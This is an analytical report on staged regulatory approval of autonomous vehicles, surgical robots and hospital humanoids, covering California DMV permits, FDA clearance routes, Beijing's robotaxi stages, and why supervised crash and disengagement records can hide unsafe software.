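The California DMV sees a description of the evidence but may not see the evidence itself. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department explains that the full material may be highly technical and voluminous. It also declined to prescribe one safety standard, because no single overarching standard exists for automated driving, and instead asks companies to state which standards and methods they used. This is reasonable while engineers still disagree about methods, but it makes consistent approval decisions harder, because two companies can submit very different arguments and the reviewer has to judge whether both are good enough.

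The company also submits data on how the cars drove. For a driverless testing permit this includes:

- total autonomous miles, with a report of each failure in the past year that stopped the system from driving reliably
- copies of the collision reports it sent to the federal road safety agency in the past year
- hard braking in the past year, in the same or a comparable domain

The DMV collects data on system failures instead of the old disengagement reports, which covered every time the system stopped driving. For driverless deployment, the company instead reports immobilizations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away.

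Hard braking means that the car loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour) of speed while slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The report must state what the system identified as the reason for braking, and one option is "no recognized object". Several reports of that kind would suggest that the car is braking for things that aren't there, which could cause the driver behind to hit it. The definition covers only roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more, so a taxi service confined to 25-mile-per-hour streets would have no hard braking to report, even if its cars braked sharply.

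The rules set no maximum for any of these measures. A company knows it needs 50,000 miles, but not how many system failures or collisions would keep it from getting a permit. By contrast, Eide and Holt's proposed gate for care robots fixes an allowable rate of interventions. A fixed rate is easier to enforce and harder to relax under commercial pressure, but it also gives companies a reason to classify incidents leniently. California relies on the judgement of its officials, who may refuse a permit if they find that the vehicles pose an unreasonable risk.

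### Why 50,000 miles?

Under the rules, completing 50,000 test miles only entitles a company to apply for deployment. Serious crashes are too rare for that distance to show that a car is safe. The DMV can request any further information it considers necessary to assess safety, and it approves deployment only if the company has also done enough testing to satisfy it that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk.

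A regulator could set such a minimum distance by looking at how far earlier successful applicants had driven before they received their permits. The threshold would be realistic, since serious companies have already met it. But the regulator would not learn whether half the distance would have been enough, or whether some unsafe companies had driven just as far.

The mileage minimum also counts all miles equally. The company must test "throughout" its intended domain, but the rules for cars do not specify how many miles it must drive at night, in rain or near schools. If it drives 49,000 miles on dry days and 1,000 in the rain, the DMV decides whether that counts as testing throughout a domain that includes rain. The department would probably learn more from a few smaller minimums for the hardest conditions than from a larger total.

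### Charging passengers

After the second 50,000 miles, the company applies for a deployment permit. The California DMV requires the company to identify the domain and certify that its vehicles are designed so that they cannot drive autonomously outside it. The DMV cannot approve a driverless application until 30 days after it has given public notice. A testing permit lasts two years, but a deployment permit remains valid until the company gives it up or the DMV suspends or revokes it.

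Even with a DMV permit, the company can't charge for rides without permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates businesses that carry paying passengers. The commission created two pilot programmes in 2018, one with a safety driver and one without, in which companies could offer the public free rides. In 2020 it added two deployment programmes that allowed fares, again one with a driver and one without. It began a new review of its rules in 2025.

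The DMV mainly checks whether the car drives safely, while the commission asks for a passenger safety plan. The plan has to cover problems that a taxi driver would normally deal with, such as a passenger who falls ill or a stranger who tries to get in.

Splitting the decision also gives opponents a second chance to object. In August 2023 the commission voted 3–1 to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. City officials had objected, partly because stopped cars had obstructed fire crews. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits about ten weeks later, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Requiring approval from two agencies had not prevented the expansion, although the commission was never mainly responsible for judging how the software drove.

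### Adding motorways

Suppose the taxi company has permission to drive on San Jose's streets at up to 45 miles per hour and wants to use motorways at 65. It needs a new approval both because a motorway is a new type of road and because the maximum speed would rise by more than 15 miles per hour. It would also need one to operate in new areas or at different hours, use a new vehicle model, change the level of automation, or remove a restriction such as a ban on driving in fog.

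1. The company simulates motorway driving in controlled conditions and decides that it is safe to continue.
2. It drives 25,000 autonomous miles with safety drivers throughout the wider domain.
3. It pays $70 and applies to modify its driverless testing permit, with a new description of its safety case, the data on failures, collisions and hard braking, and a copy of its notice to local authorities.
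4. If the DMV agrees, the company tests on motorways with nobody in the driver's seat.
5. It pays $3,275 and applies to amend its deployment permit. This also takes 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case, and the company can't offer the new service until the DMV approves it.
6. It obtains any further approval that the Utilities Commission requires.

The company may be able to skip steps 3 and 4. For an amended deployment permit, the California DMV accepts 25,000 miles under either a drivered or a driverless testing permit. The wording of the rule would let the company go directly from motorway tests with a safety driver to a public service without one. The first deployment permit does not allow this. The company has already shown that its cars can run without a driver on city streets, which is a reason to require less the second time. The DMV could still ask for driverless motorway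 tests, and it should in this case, because a car that fails at 45 miles per hour can often pull over, while one that fails in the middle lane of a motorway may have nowhere safe to stop.

Counting miles also means that motorway testing takes less time. A taxi that averages 15 miles per hour in the city needs 1,667 hours to cover 25,000 miles, whereas a car at a steady 65 needs 385. That leaves less than a quarter of the time for something to go wrong, and the faster car also meets fewer pedestrians and junctions per mile. The 25,000 miles must cover the whole domain, including streets the company already serves, and the rule doesn't specify how many must be on motorways.

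A company may raise the maximum speed by up to 15 miles per hour over the figure on its permit without a new application, provided it changes nothing else on the list. Going from 45 to 60 increases a car's kinetic energy by 78 per cent, but going from 25 to 40 increases it by 156 per cent, and the streets where cars drive at 25 are likely to have more people on foot. A percentage limit on speed increases would be more sensible.

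Waymo's experience suggests that getting permits is not always the slowest part of expanding a driverless service. The Utilities Commission cleared Waymo in March 2024 to carry passengers on motorways around San Francisco and Los Angeles, but the company kept to a stricter limit of its own and did not open motorway rides to the general public until November 2025, twenty months later.

Some important changes do not need substantive review. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules distinguishes changes to the domain or vehicle platform, which do need it, from basic updates to a testing permit, such as adding vehicles. A company can therefore greatly enlarge its test fleet without driving more qualifying miles. The department records the software version to track risks, but a new version is not on the list of changes that require a new application. The taxi company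 could therefore replace much of its driving software without a new application, although it would need approval to start service an hour earlier in the morning.

### Cities get a notice

Before testing without a driver, the company must send the local authorities a written notice listing the domain, all the public roads it will use, the start date, the days and hours, the number and types of vehicles, and a contact person. The company certifies to the DMV that it has sent the notice. The rules don't give the local authorities a veto over the testing.

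A similar notice is required before deployment, but it need not include the number of vehicles. Cities therefore lose their right to that figure when the fleet is likely to grow. San Jose, for example, could be notified of ten test cars but not of a later expansion to five hundred taxis.

The state has good reasons not to give every city a vote. A taxi that crosses six municipal borders on the way to the airport could need six permits, and few cities employ anyone who can assess a safety case. But cities know which streets flood and where fire engines pull out, and the state could ask for this information before it approves a domain while still making the decision itself. Once the cars are running, local emergency officials can order them away from an emergency, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

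### Do the extra steps change anything?

Texas has fewer steps than California. A 2017 law allowed driverless vehicles on its roads without a special state permit if they could obey traffic law, carried a recording device, had insurance and met federal standards. It also prevented cities from adding their own rules. Since 2026, Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, has required commercial operators to get authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles. An operator must attest that its vehicles meet the legal conditions and can stop safely if the system fails, and must supply a plan for emergency crews. It does not have to complete a minimum mileage with a safety driver first. The state can suspend or restrict the authorization if the vehicles endanger the public.

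California's permit steps affect how closely people supervise the cars. In the summer of 2025, Tesla offered rides in Austin with an employee in the passenger seat. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where it had no driverless permit, it kept a person in the driver's seat. This difference shows that the permits constrain companies, but not that the extra supervision prevented any crashes.

Crash records are harder to interpret. Waymo operates in both states, but Austin and San Francisco differ in their traffic, streets and weather, and Waymo had years of driverless experience before it opened in Austin. A low crash rate in Austin might partly reflect what Waymo had learned under California's rules. Less careful companies might also choose Texas because it has fewer requirements, so a worse record there would not prove that California's requirements make cars safer. The mileage thresholds are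 too recent to have much of a record.

Individual accidents don't settle the matter either. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, which required little of companies at the time. But the car had a safety driver, and Uber also held a California testing permit then, so it could have run a similar test in California. Cruise had gone through California's full sequence of permits before its car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

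Twenty-three manufacturers were already testing with drivers in California in early 2017, according to the California DMV, but only three companies held deployment permits at the end of 2025. The small number of permits doesn't by itself show that the permit process stopped unsafe cars, because many developers ran out of money, merged or never applied. To judge that, one would need to know how many applications the department rejected or sent back, and why.

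The drawbacks of staged approval are also uncertain. California lost considerable ground in driverless trucking to states such as Texas and Arizona, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, a trade press report. That is weak evidence against staged approval, because until April 2026 California prohibited driverless heavy trucks outright instead of approving them in stages. A vice president of Kodiak AI, which develops driverless trucks, told CCJ that the new rules allow innovation to proceed while ensuring strong state oversight.

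Trucks may now provide a better test of whether California's steps are worth the delay. A company that already operates in Texas can count up to 400,000 miles driven there toward the 500,000 it must complete with a safety driver, but it must drive the rest in California and submit a safety case. The California steps are probably worthwhile if they repeatedly uncover faults that the company missed in Texas. If they only confirm what it already knew, California could accept more evidence from other states and have its reviewers focus on new conditions.

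## How medical robots are approved for more autonomy

No American body decides when surgical robots may become more autonomous, whereas one department in California decides when a company may take the safety driver out of a car. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a surgical robot and for which uses, and each hospital decides which surgeons may operate with it. The FDA reviews automated functions as features of the device, but it does not rank surgical robots by level of autonomy. A robot can therefore take over more of the surgeon's work without anyone separately deciding that it should.

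### Three routes to the American market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. A device's route to market depends on its class and on whether a similar device is already on sale.

| Route | When it applies | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device, the "predicate", is already on the market | The new device is substantially equivalent to the predicate |
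| De Novo | No predicate exists, and the risk is low to moderate | General rules, plus controls that the FDA writes for this type of device, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
| Premarket approval | The device is high-risk | The device is safe and effective on its own evidence, usually including clinical trials |

For a 510(k), the new robot must have the same intended use as the predicate. It may use different technology if that technology doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness and the company shows that the robot is as safe and effective as the predicate. Laboratory tests are often enough, but the FDA can ask for clinical data.

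The FDA cleared its first surgical robot, a camera holder called AESOP, in 1993 through the 510(k) route as a moderate-risk device. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, a systematic review by Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), reports that this set the precedent for later robots. More autonomous robots have mostly followed the same route because their makers leave the final decision to the surgeon, who reviews the robot's plan or starts its automated action.

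Suppose a company sells a robot that cuts bone along a line the surgeon draws. The next version suggests a line, which the surgeon can redraw. A third version suggests the line and starts cutting when the surgeon presses a button, and a fourth also adjusts the line during the cut. The company uses each version as the predicate for the next. By the end, the surgeon approves a finished plan instead of drawing the line, but the FDA has only compared each version with the one before it. Lee and colleagues use the term "predicate creep" for a series of small changes that leads to a much more complex device. An FDA reviewer could stop this process by finding that one of the changes raises a different question of safety, but no rule specifies how much autonomy a company can add before that happens.

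### A prostate robot's path through the rules

The AquaBeam robot, which removes prostate tissue with a jet of water, shows how evidence can become sparser after the first approval. The surgeon maps the tissue on an ultrasound image, and the robot then cuts it. No similar device existed, so the robot's maker, Procept BioRobotics, used the FDA's De Novo route. The FDA's decision drew on a trial in 181 patients comparing the robot with the standard operation. The company said that the robot worked equally well and was safer (Perriello, 2017, *Procept BioRobotics wins de novo nod from FDA for Aquabeam prostate treatment*).

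The FDA then wrote controls for all robots of this type, which appear in the eCFR's *Fluid jet system for prostate tissue removal*, part of the government's online code of regulations. They require:

- clinical testing that records harms and improvement in symptoms
- animal tests showing that the jet does not injure neighbouring tissue
- measurements of how accurately and consistently the jet hits its target
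- an analysis of software hazards
- training for doctors on "how to override or stop resection"

The training rule relies on a doctor who is watching and can stop the jet in time. The regulation does not specify who must watch or how closely, whereas the Zoox letter required an attentive remote assistant at all times.

Once the AquaBeam was on the market, later robots of the same type could use what the FDA calls the "less-burdensome" 510(k) process. Non-clinical tests compared the next version with the original, according to Innolitics, which publishes digests of FDA clearances. In October 2025 the FDA cleared a version of the AquaBeam's successor, HYDROS, with an updated AI model for identifying anatomical landmarks. Innolitics says this clearance was also based on non-clinical performance and equivalence to an earlier, legally marketed device.

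A new 181-patient trial for every change of handpiece would delay useful improvements and expose patients to research for little reason. It is less clear whether a change to the AI model should also be exempt. If the model marks a landmark in the wrong place and the surgeon accepts the mark, the robot may cut in the wrong place, however accurate its movements are. Laboratory tests can measure how often the model is wrong, but not how often a busy surgeon notices.

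### What the 2024 review counted

Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 device records to find every surgical robot that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. They found 49 and rated each on a five-level scale that closely resembles the one Yang and colleagues proposed.

| Level | Robots | Robots with clinical data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the surgeon controls the robot continuously | 42 (86%) | 13 (31%) | da Vinci, which a surgeon steers from a console |
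| 2: the robot performs a preprogrammed task | 4 (8%) | 3 (75%) | AquaBeam |
| 3: the robot generates a plan for the patient | 3 (6%) | 3 (100%) | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants while the surgeon watches |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | – | – |
| All | 49 | 19 (39%) | |

The FDA cleared six of the seven robots above Level 1, including all three at Level 3, through the 510(k) route. A robot that plans its own cuts has therefore been able to gain clearance through comparison with an older device. The more autonomous robots had clinical data more often, which suggests that the FDA or the companies wanted stronger evidence for them. But seven robots are too few to establish a pattern, and the count does not measure the quality of the clinical data.

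The review also gives some reason to doubt that autonomy has increased quickly. Two of the three Level 3 robots were first cleared in 2011 and the third in 2015, so no new robot reached that level in the following eight years. The three robots mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles, tasks in which software can plan from an image and the target moves relatively little. Soft organs deform as the surgeon handles them, and this has probably limited autonomy more than the FDA has. However, first clearances don't reflect upgrades, and 15 of the 49 robots were on the market before 2015 and later received further clearances for expanded capabilities.

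The FDA's vocabulary makes such upgrades harder to follow. According to the FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, a robotically-assisted surgical device is "not actually a robot", since a person has to control it directly throughout the operation. The FDA described the Senhance system the same way when clearing it, but Lee and colleagues put it at Level 2, partly because it can move its camera automatically. They also found three robots whose makers advertised machine learning that the FDA's summaries did not mention. Either the makers exaggerated in their advertising or the public summaries left out something a hospital would want to know.

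### Would approval by level work?

As one possible remedy, Lee and colleagues mention treating robots at Levels 4 and 5 as high-risk devices that need premarket approval. That would create a clear approval requirement for moving from a robot that proposes to one that decides. It would also require much more time and money from companies, and small firms would find it hardest to pay.

A gate of this kind requires agreement on what counts as Level 4. *Surgery 4.0* (2026) classifies procedures by whether the robot or the surgeon removes the tissue, so it puts robotic bone milling and laser eye surgery at Level 4. Lee and colleagues put the same kind of bone mill at Level 3 because the surgeon approves the plan and supervises. Companies would have good reason to argue for the lower level.

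*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* (Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a surgical society's data science committee, proposes three tiers of risk instead. Its examples include robots that reached the market more recently. The Maestro, which uses AI to control the surgeon's camera, received 510(k) clearance and falls in the middle tier. The Versius and MIRA robots, whose instruments are controlled by a surgeon, took the De Novo route and fall in the top tier, which covers both autonomous systems and novel devices without clear predicates. The tiers therefore combine novelty with autonomy, and a robot that moves a camera by itself ranks below robots that move only under a surgeon's control. That ranking may be right, since a misplaced camera does less harm than a misplaced blade, but a company could not tell from the tiers what extra evidence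 more autonomy requires.

The top tier would require multi-phase trials, registries and automatic shutdown triggers. Guzman and colleagues write "X" in place of both the minimum number of procedures and the number of hours a company has to report a critical incident.

### IDEAL: from the first patient to everyday use

Surgeons have their own staged scheme for testing new operations and devices. It dates from 2009 and is called IDEAL (idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study). The stages resemble the phases of a drug trial, but *Health technology assessment of surgical robots* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) explains why surgery needs a different sequence. Results depend on the surgeon's skill, teams keep modifying the technique during early cases, and patients and surgeons often have preferences that make it hard to assign treatments at random.

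| Stage | Purpose | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Preclinical development | No patients |
| 1: Idea | Show that the idea works | Fewer than ten carefully selected patients |
| 2a: Development | Refine the technique | A few selected patients |
| 2b: Exploration | Learn how it performs with more surgeons and patients | A larger group |
| 3: Assessment | Compare it with the best current treatment | Enough patients for a comparison, at random if possible |
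| 4: Long-term study | Watch for late or rare problems | Patients in everyday practice |

A consensus statement in *Nature Medicine* adapted the scheme to robots in 2024. The group behind it had 81 researchers from 12 countries, according to UCLH (2024), the London hospital trust that helped lead the work. They examined each stage from the viewpoints of the device, the clinician, the patient and the health system. The IDEAL Collaboration's *The IDEAL Robotics Colloquium* (2024) argues that AI and growing autonomy make one-off evaluation obsolete, so evaluation will have to be continuous. According to *Upcoming multi-visceral robotic surgery systems*, the statement recommends that teams document every change to the device during the early stages. Without such a record, a surgeon who sees fewer complications after the twentieth patient can't tell whether the cause was the team's growing skill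 or a change in the software.

Hospitals have used the IDEAL scheme to introduce robots in stages. *IDEAL–compliant implementation of the Dexter® surgical robot in cholecystectomy* describes how a team introduced a robot for gallbladder removal. The team first trained on cadavers and laboratory models, then performed pilot operations, and analysed interim results before wider use.

IDEAL is voluntary, however, and a company may sell a cleared robot without completing the stages. *Evaluation status of current and emerging minimally invasive robotic surgical platforms* found published evaluations mostly at stages 0 to 2b. Only robots from Intuitive, the maker of the da Vinci, had gone through every stage, after more than twenty years on the market. This gap is partly unavoidable because newer companies haven't had time to collect long-term results. A hospital can also ignore a stage 3 result.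 Zhang and colleagues cite ROLARR, a randomised trial that found no significant advantage for robotic over conventional keyhole surgery, but the use of robots continued to grow.

The IDEAL stages mainly expand use to more patients, surgeons and hospitals. They don't include separate stages for letting the robot do more of the operation. If a surgeon-controlled robot has reached stage 4 and its maker adds a function that cuts automatically, the robot should probably go back to stage 1, because the thousands of earlier operations tested the surgeon's decisions rather than the robot's.

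*From scanner to scalpel*, an adaptation for AI in radiology and neurosurgery, warns against judging maturity by patient numbers, since developers may train an algorithm on millions of past records without ever trying it in live use. It includes silent tests as a useful step between tests on old data and live tests. In a silent test, the software runs during real care but does not influence it. A surgical robot could plan its cuts while the surgeon operates, and the team could later compare the plan with the surgeon's actual cuts, at no risk to the patient. This would expose many bad plans, but it would not show how well the robot responds to the results of its own cuts.

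### The hospital's own gate

FDA clearance of a surgical robot doesn't entitle a surgeon to use it. The FDA leaves surgeons' training to manufacturers, doctors and hospitals, and does not supervise or accredit it. It also notes that its clearances for operations often performed on cancer patients are based on 30 days of follow-up, so a hospital that wants to know about survival needs other evidence.

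A typical American hospital approves surgeons to use a robot in stages. One committee considers whether to buy the robot, and a credentials committee considers each surgeon who wants to use it. The surgeon takes the manufacturer's course, practises on a simulator, and performs the first operations with a proctor, an experienced user who watches and advises. The credentials committee reviews the results, and the hospital's governing body grants the surgeon the "privilege" of operating with the robot without a proctor.

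Surgeons may complete very few proctored operations before using a robot without a proctor. In 2008, a urologist in Washington State removed a patient's prostate with a da Vinci robot after only two proctored cases. It was his first robotic operation without a proctor, and the patient suffered serious complications. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the state's Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital about the robot's dangers, even if it had warned the surgeon. Without those warnings, a hospital can't set sensible requirements for operating without a proctor.

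Surgeons, hospital leaders and ethics boards can each stop robotic surgery. The operating surgeon can switch to a conventional technique at any moment. Hospital leaders can suspend one surgeon's privileges under the medical staff's rules, or take the robot out of use for everyone. If the robot is part of a clinical study, the ethics board that approved the study can halt it. It helps to agree in advance on what would trigger each step, because a department that has spent $2 million on a robot will be reluctant to stop using it after a week of bad results.

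Credentialing approves the surgeon and assumes that the robot will stay much the same. If an update lets the robot propose cuts that the surgeon used to plan, the surgeon's existing privileges may cover the new function without another proctored case. Hospitals could instead treat each new automated function as a new procedure. Proctoring would also have to change, because a surgeon who supervises a robot needs to catch its mistakes, and the robot may make none in the first five operations. A simulator that inserts faults would test that skill better than five operations in which nothing goes wrong.

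### Humanoids in the operating room

In *Humanoid robots in the operating room*, published in July 2026, Kernbach, Brat and colleagues propose that humanoid robots start with the work around surgery, and exclude surgery itself until the robots have succeeded at every earlier stage. They reason that hospitals built operating rooms for human bodies, so a robot with two arms and two legs could use the existing drawers, trolleys and touchscreens.

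| Step | What the robot does | How the team judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Recognises, grasps and hands over objects | Completion scores, or pass and fail |
| Varied settings | Repeats its skills in simulations and lower-risk places such as homes | Success in unfamiliar conditions |
| Rehearsal | Works in a realistic operating room without a patient | Separate scores for understanding an instruction and carrying it out |
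| Stage 1 | Cleans and prepares the room between operations | "Predefined safety thresholds" |
| Stage 2 | Takes on tasks of the circulating nurse, who fetches supplies, and the scrub nurse, who hands over sterile instruments | Validation at each increase in autonomy |

The main text gives no numbers for those thresholds, so a hospital that adopted the plan would have to decide how many rooms the robot must clean, how many errors it may make, and who judges the result. Eide and Holt's proposed gate for care robots is untested, but a hospital could apply it now.

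The figures that Kernbach and colleagues report come from other research and show that the robots still need much improvement. In one set of experiments, a robot's success rate at placing objects rose from 32 to 71 per cent. An earlier, non-humanoid robotic scrub nurse responded correctly to 94.2 per cent of spoken commands under controlled conditions. Humanoids have assisted with keyhole surgery and with an operation on a cadaver, but a person controlled them remotely. Kernbach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has evaluated autonomous humanoids in a clinical environment and that the robots still often lose their balance. They also accept that wheeled robots may suit the early, well-defined jobs better.

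Stage 2 is too broad because it includes both fetching a box of sutures from a cupboard and passing a scalpel over an open abdomen. These tasks carry different risks, and doing the first safely is little evidence that a robot can do the second safely. Splitting the stage would let the hospital keep the robot out of the sterile area until it had worked outside that area during real operations.

Stage 1 may also be less safe than it looks. If the robot misses a contaminated surface, nobody will see anything to correct at the time, but the next patient may develop an infection days later. Counting interventions would not detect this, so the hospital would need to swab the surfaces the robot has cleaned and track infection rates.

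### Are homes a safer place to practise?

Kernbach and colleagues suggest that humanoids gather experience in homes and elder care "under lower-stakes conditions" before they enter the operating room. This is plausible in one respect, because a home has no open wounds or sterile instruments, and a dropped cup rarely endangers anyone.

Between patients, the only people near a robot in an operating room are trained, alert staff who can press a stop button. A home may have a loose rug, and the only person there may be frail. If a humanoid falls on an 85-year-old, she may break a hip and lie there for hours before anyone comes. Homes also vary far more than operating rooms do, and Eide and Holt's scheme requires separate evidence for them.

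The evidence for the claim is also thin. Kernbach and colleagues cite at least 12 studies in which humanoids supported everyday life, kept older people company or led exercises, in supervised homes and assisted-living facilities. The supervision helped keep those settings low-risk. Leading an exercise class safely is also little evidence that a robot can disinfect a table or carry a tray of instruments past tangled cables.

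A hospital's empty operating rooms at night would be a better place to test the robot. It would have to work around real doors, cables and equipment while a technician watched, and staff could clean the room again before morning. Testing in homes should come later, once the robot can fall or fail without hurting anyone.

### A robot that operates on gallbladders

The best-known recent demonstration of autonomous surgery is *SRT-H* (Kim et al., 2025), in which a team led by Johns Hopkins University trained a robot to perform part of a gallbladder removal by imitating recordings of humans doing it. The robot has to find the duct and the artery, grip them, place clips and cut between the clips, a sequence of 17 tasks.

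The system has two layers. A high-level model processes the camera images and outputs an instruction in plain language, such as to clip the duct. A low-level model turns the instruction into arm movements. If a movement goes slightly wrong, the high-level model can output a correction, so the robot can recover from a poor grip without starting again.

The team tested the robot on eight pig gallbladders outside the body. It completed all eight without human intervention, though more slowly than a surgeon would. This is impressive for soft tissue that varies from one animal to the next, but eight is a small sample. A robot that failed one time in four would still have about a 10 per cent chance of completing eight in a row.

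In later work, *SurgVIL* (2026) uses openly available surgical videos to provide more training data. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) gives the robot a more limited task, following the surgeon's thread during stitching, and concludes that this assistance is feasible. Neither tested a robot operating alone on patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reports that, as of January 2026, no clinical investigation of autonomous surgical AI had involved human patients.

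In IDEAL's terms, the gallbladder robot is at stage 0. Several gates remain before a hospital could offer it:

1. Tests in living animals, where tissue bleeds and moves with each breath.
2. Permission from the FDA and an ethics board to try it on a first few patients.
3. Larger studies, including a comparison with human surgeons that is big enough to detect rare injuries to the bile duct.
4. De Novo classification or premarket approval, since a robot that decides where to clip and cut has no obvious predicate.
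5. Each hospital's decision on which surgeons may supervise it, and after what training.

The robot could take on part of the operation before it can do all of it. A surgeon could free the gallbladder from the surrounding tissue, let the robot do the clipping and cutting, and then finish the operation. Because the instructions are in plain language, the surgeon could also reduce supervision gradually, approving every instruction in the first operations and later only those that lead to a cut, which nobody can undo. This would allow the surgeon to block a wrong decision, such as an order to cut the wrong duct. But the arm could still carry out a correct order badly, so the surgeon would still need to watch the instruments and be able to stop them within a fraction of a second.

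## How human supervision is reduced, and what it hides

Companies tend to withdraw safety drivers and robot attendants in roughly the same stages. At first a person sits at the controls. Next the person stays on board or walks alongside, able to stop the machine but not to steer it. Then a remote worker watches each machine, later one worker watches several, and finally remote staff look at a machine only when it sends a request for help. Surgery is different, because a surgeon who may have to stop a blade within a fraction of a second can't leave the operating table.

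Each reduction in supervision lengthens the time before a human can act. A safety driver with hands near the wheel may correct the steering in about a second. Someone monitoring twenty cars on a screen may need longer just to notice which one is in trouble, and someone who responds only to requests won't help a car that doesn't detect its own mistake. Direct supervision therefore ends well before the company stops employing supervisors. Some rules, such as San Mateo County's requirement for a supervisor on the premises, never allow the later steps.

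### Beijing moved the operator seat by seat

In 2021, Beijing divided its robotaxi tests into three steps, according to China Daily's *Beijing Enters into Robotaxi Commercialization* (2023). The safety operator would sit in the driver's seat, then in the front passenger seat, and then leave the car. In practice, the city added a step with the operator in the back seat. Two companies, Baidu and Pony.ai, went through the sequence in the same 60 square kilometres of Yizhuang, a southern suburb also known as Beijing E-Town.

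| Permits issued | Where the safety operator was | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Front passenger seat | 14 in total |
| November 2022 | Back seat | Up to 10 per company |
| March 2023 | Outside the car, supervising remotely | 10 per company |

The first row comes from Fan (2022), *Beijing approves nation's first driverless robotaxi permits*, the second from China Daily, and the details of the third from Beijing E-Town (2023). In September 2023, Beijing let both companies charge for rides with no staff in the car.

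Beijing kept the area fixed and the fleet small while it removed the operator. If the cars had started to drive worse, the city could have ruled out unfamiliar streets as the cause. The companies had some experience before the first of these permits. Beijing had opened the area to driverless tests in October 2021, and by April 2022 Pony.ai had covered 200,000 kilometres in such tests across China, according to China Electronics News (2022).

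A supervisor in the back seat has a poorer view of the road and less chance of reacting in time than one in the front passenger seat, who can reach a stop button. Putting an employee in the back makes more sense as a rehearsal for driverless service, with the employee there to deal with a confused passenger or a car that won't move.

Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, allows road tests, demonstration rides and trial commercial service, each with or without a driver. Its rules, *无锡市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则*, require companies to progress one level at a time. For cars with a driver, companies can apply to use designated roads and areas throughout the city, but driverless cars, including remotely driven ones, must stay within areas the city designates for them.

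China's national government was more cautious at first. Its draft guidelines from August 2022 required a human operator for cars at Levels 3 and 4, and let a remote driver replace the person on board only at Level 5, according to TechNode's *China drafts national guidelines for commercial driverless robotaxis* (2022). The draft tied supervision to what the manufacturer claimed the car could do, whereas Beijing tied it to the stage the company had reached.

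A car labeled driverless can also have an operator in it. Beijing later approved a WeRide model for "fully driverless" commercial rides, but the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Expands Its Unmanned Driving Fleet! Up to Five Passengers Per Ride* says safety regulations reserve the model's driver's seat for the operator.

### A clean record can hide a dangerous car

Suppose a car's software makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles, and its safety driver catches 99 per cent of these mistakes. California requires 50,000 miles of testing before a company can apply to test without a driver. Over that distance, the company should expect five dangerous mistakes but only 0.05 crashes, which gives it about a 95 per cent chance of finishing without a crash. If it then removes the driver and the software doesn't improve, it should expect five crashes over the next 50,000 miles, with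 less than a 1 per cent chance of avoiding them all.

The supervised crash rate depends on both the software and the driver:

crashes per mile = dangerous mistakes per mile × share of mistakes the driver misses

If a second car's software makes a dangerous mistake only once every million miles and its driver catches none of them, the company should again expect 0.05 crashes over 50,000 miles. Without a driver, the second car would be a hundred times safer than the first, but the two cars' crash records would probably look identical.

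The first driver would probably have to prevent about five crashes, and the second would prevent none. Anyone deciding whether to remove a driver therefore needs to know how often the driver prevented a crash as well as how often the car crashed. Five prevented crashes are still few for estimating a rate, but they are a much better warning than none.

The hypothetical hospital would likewise have to count each time the attendant pulls a drip stand out of the robot's way, as well as each press of the stop button.

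### Why interventions are hard to count

From 2014 until it changed its rules in 2026, California required self-driving car companies to report their "disengagements" each year, the times when a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. In 2019, Waymo averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement and Cruise 12,221, according to Claims Journal (2020), which also reported that some of the companies questioned the value of the data.

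The number of disengagements depends partly on the test driver. A cautious driver who takes over whenever a cyclist wobbles will record more disengagements, and run a safer test, than one who waits to see what the car does. A company could therefore raise its published average of miles per disengagement without improving its software, by telling drivers to wait longer or by testing on empty roads. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

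The definition of a disengagement was also unclear. Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, an analysis by a campaign group, described it as a takeover required by a system failure or for safety. When the California DMV explained why it was abolishing the reports, it said companies had been required to report any deactivation, including routine ones. If companies differed in the same way over what to report, their totals measured different things.

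Under the California DMV's new rules, a company reports a takeover only if the safety driver was responding to a malfunction that prevented the system from driving reliably. It must report such a takeover even if a simulation suggests the failure would have done no harm. The monthly report gives the time, location and cause in plain language. This duty began in late August 2026, 120 days after the rules took effect, so there is hardly any data yet.

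Companies had argued that disengagements often happen for routine reasons and have little to do with safety. The California DMV agreed, and its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* presents the change as a way to focus on the takeovers that matter for safety. The department can also find problems through the collision and hard-braking reports listed in its *Reporting Requirements* (2026).

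However, a system can make a dangerous decision without malfunctioning. Suppose every sensor and computer works, but the software predicts that a pedestrian will stop at the kerb. She doesn't, and the safety driver brakes. The company could argue that nothing broke and leave the event out of its report. The masking example needs to include interventions like this, but the company has an interest in classifying them as precautions.

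The old reports were sometimes useful. Consumer Watchdog used them to show that miles per disengagement at Nuro, a company working with Uber on a robotaxi service, fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025. The software may have become worse, but Nuro may also have moved to harder roads or told its drivers to be more careful. A regulator who saw the drop could have asked which explanation was right, and might not have known to ask without it.

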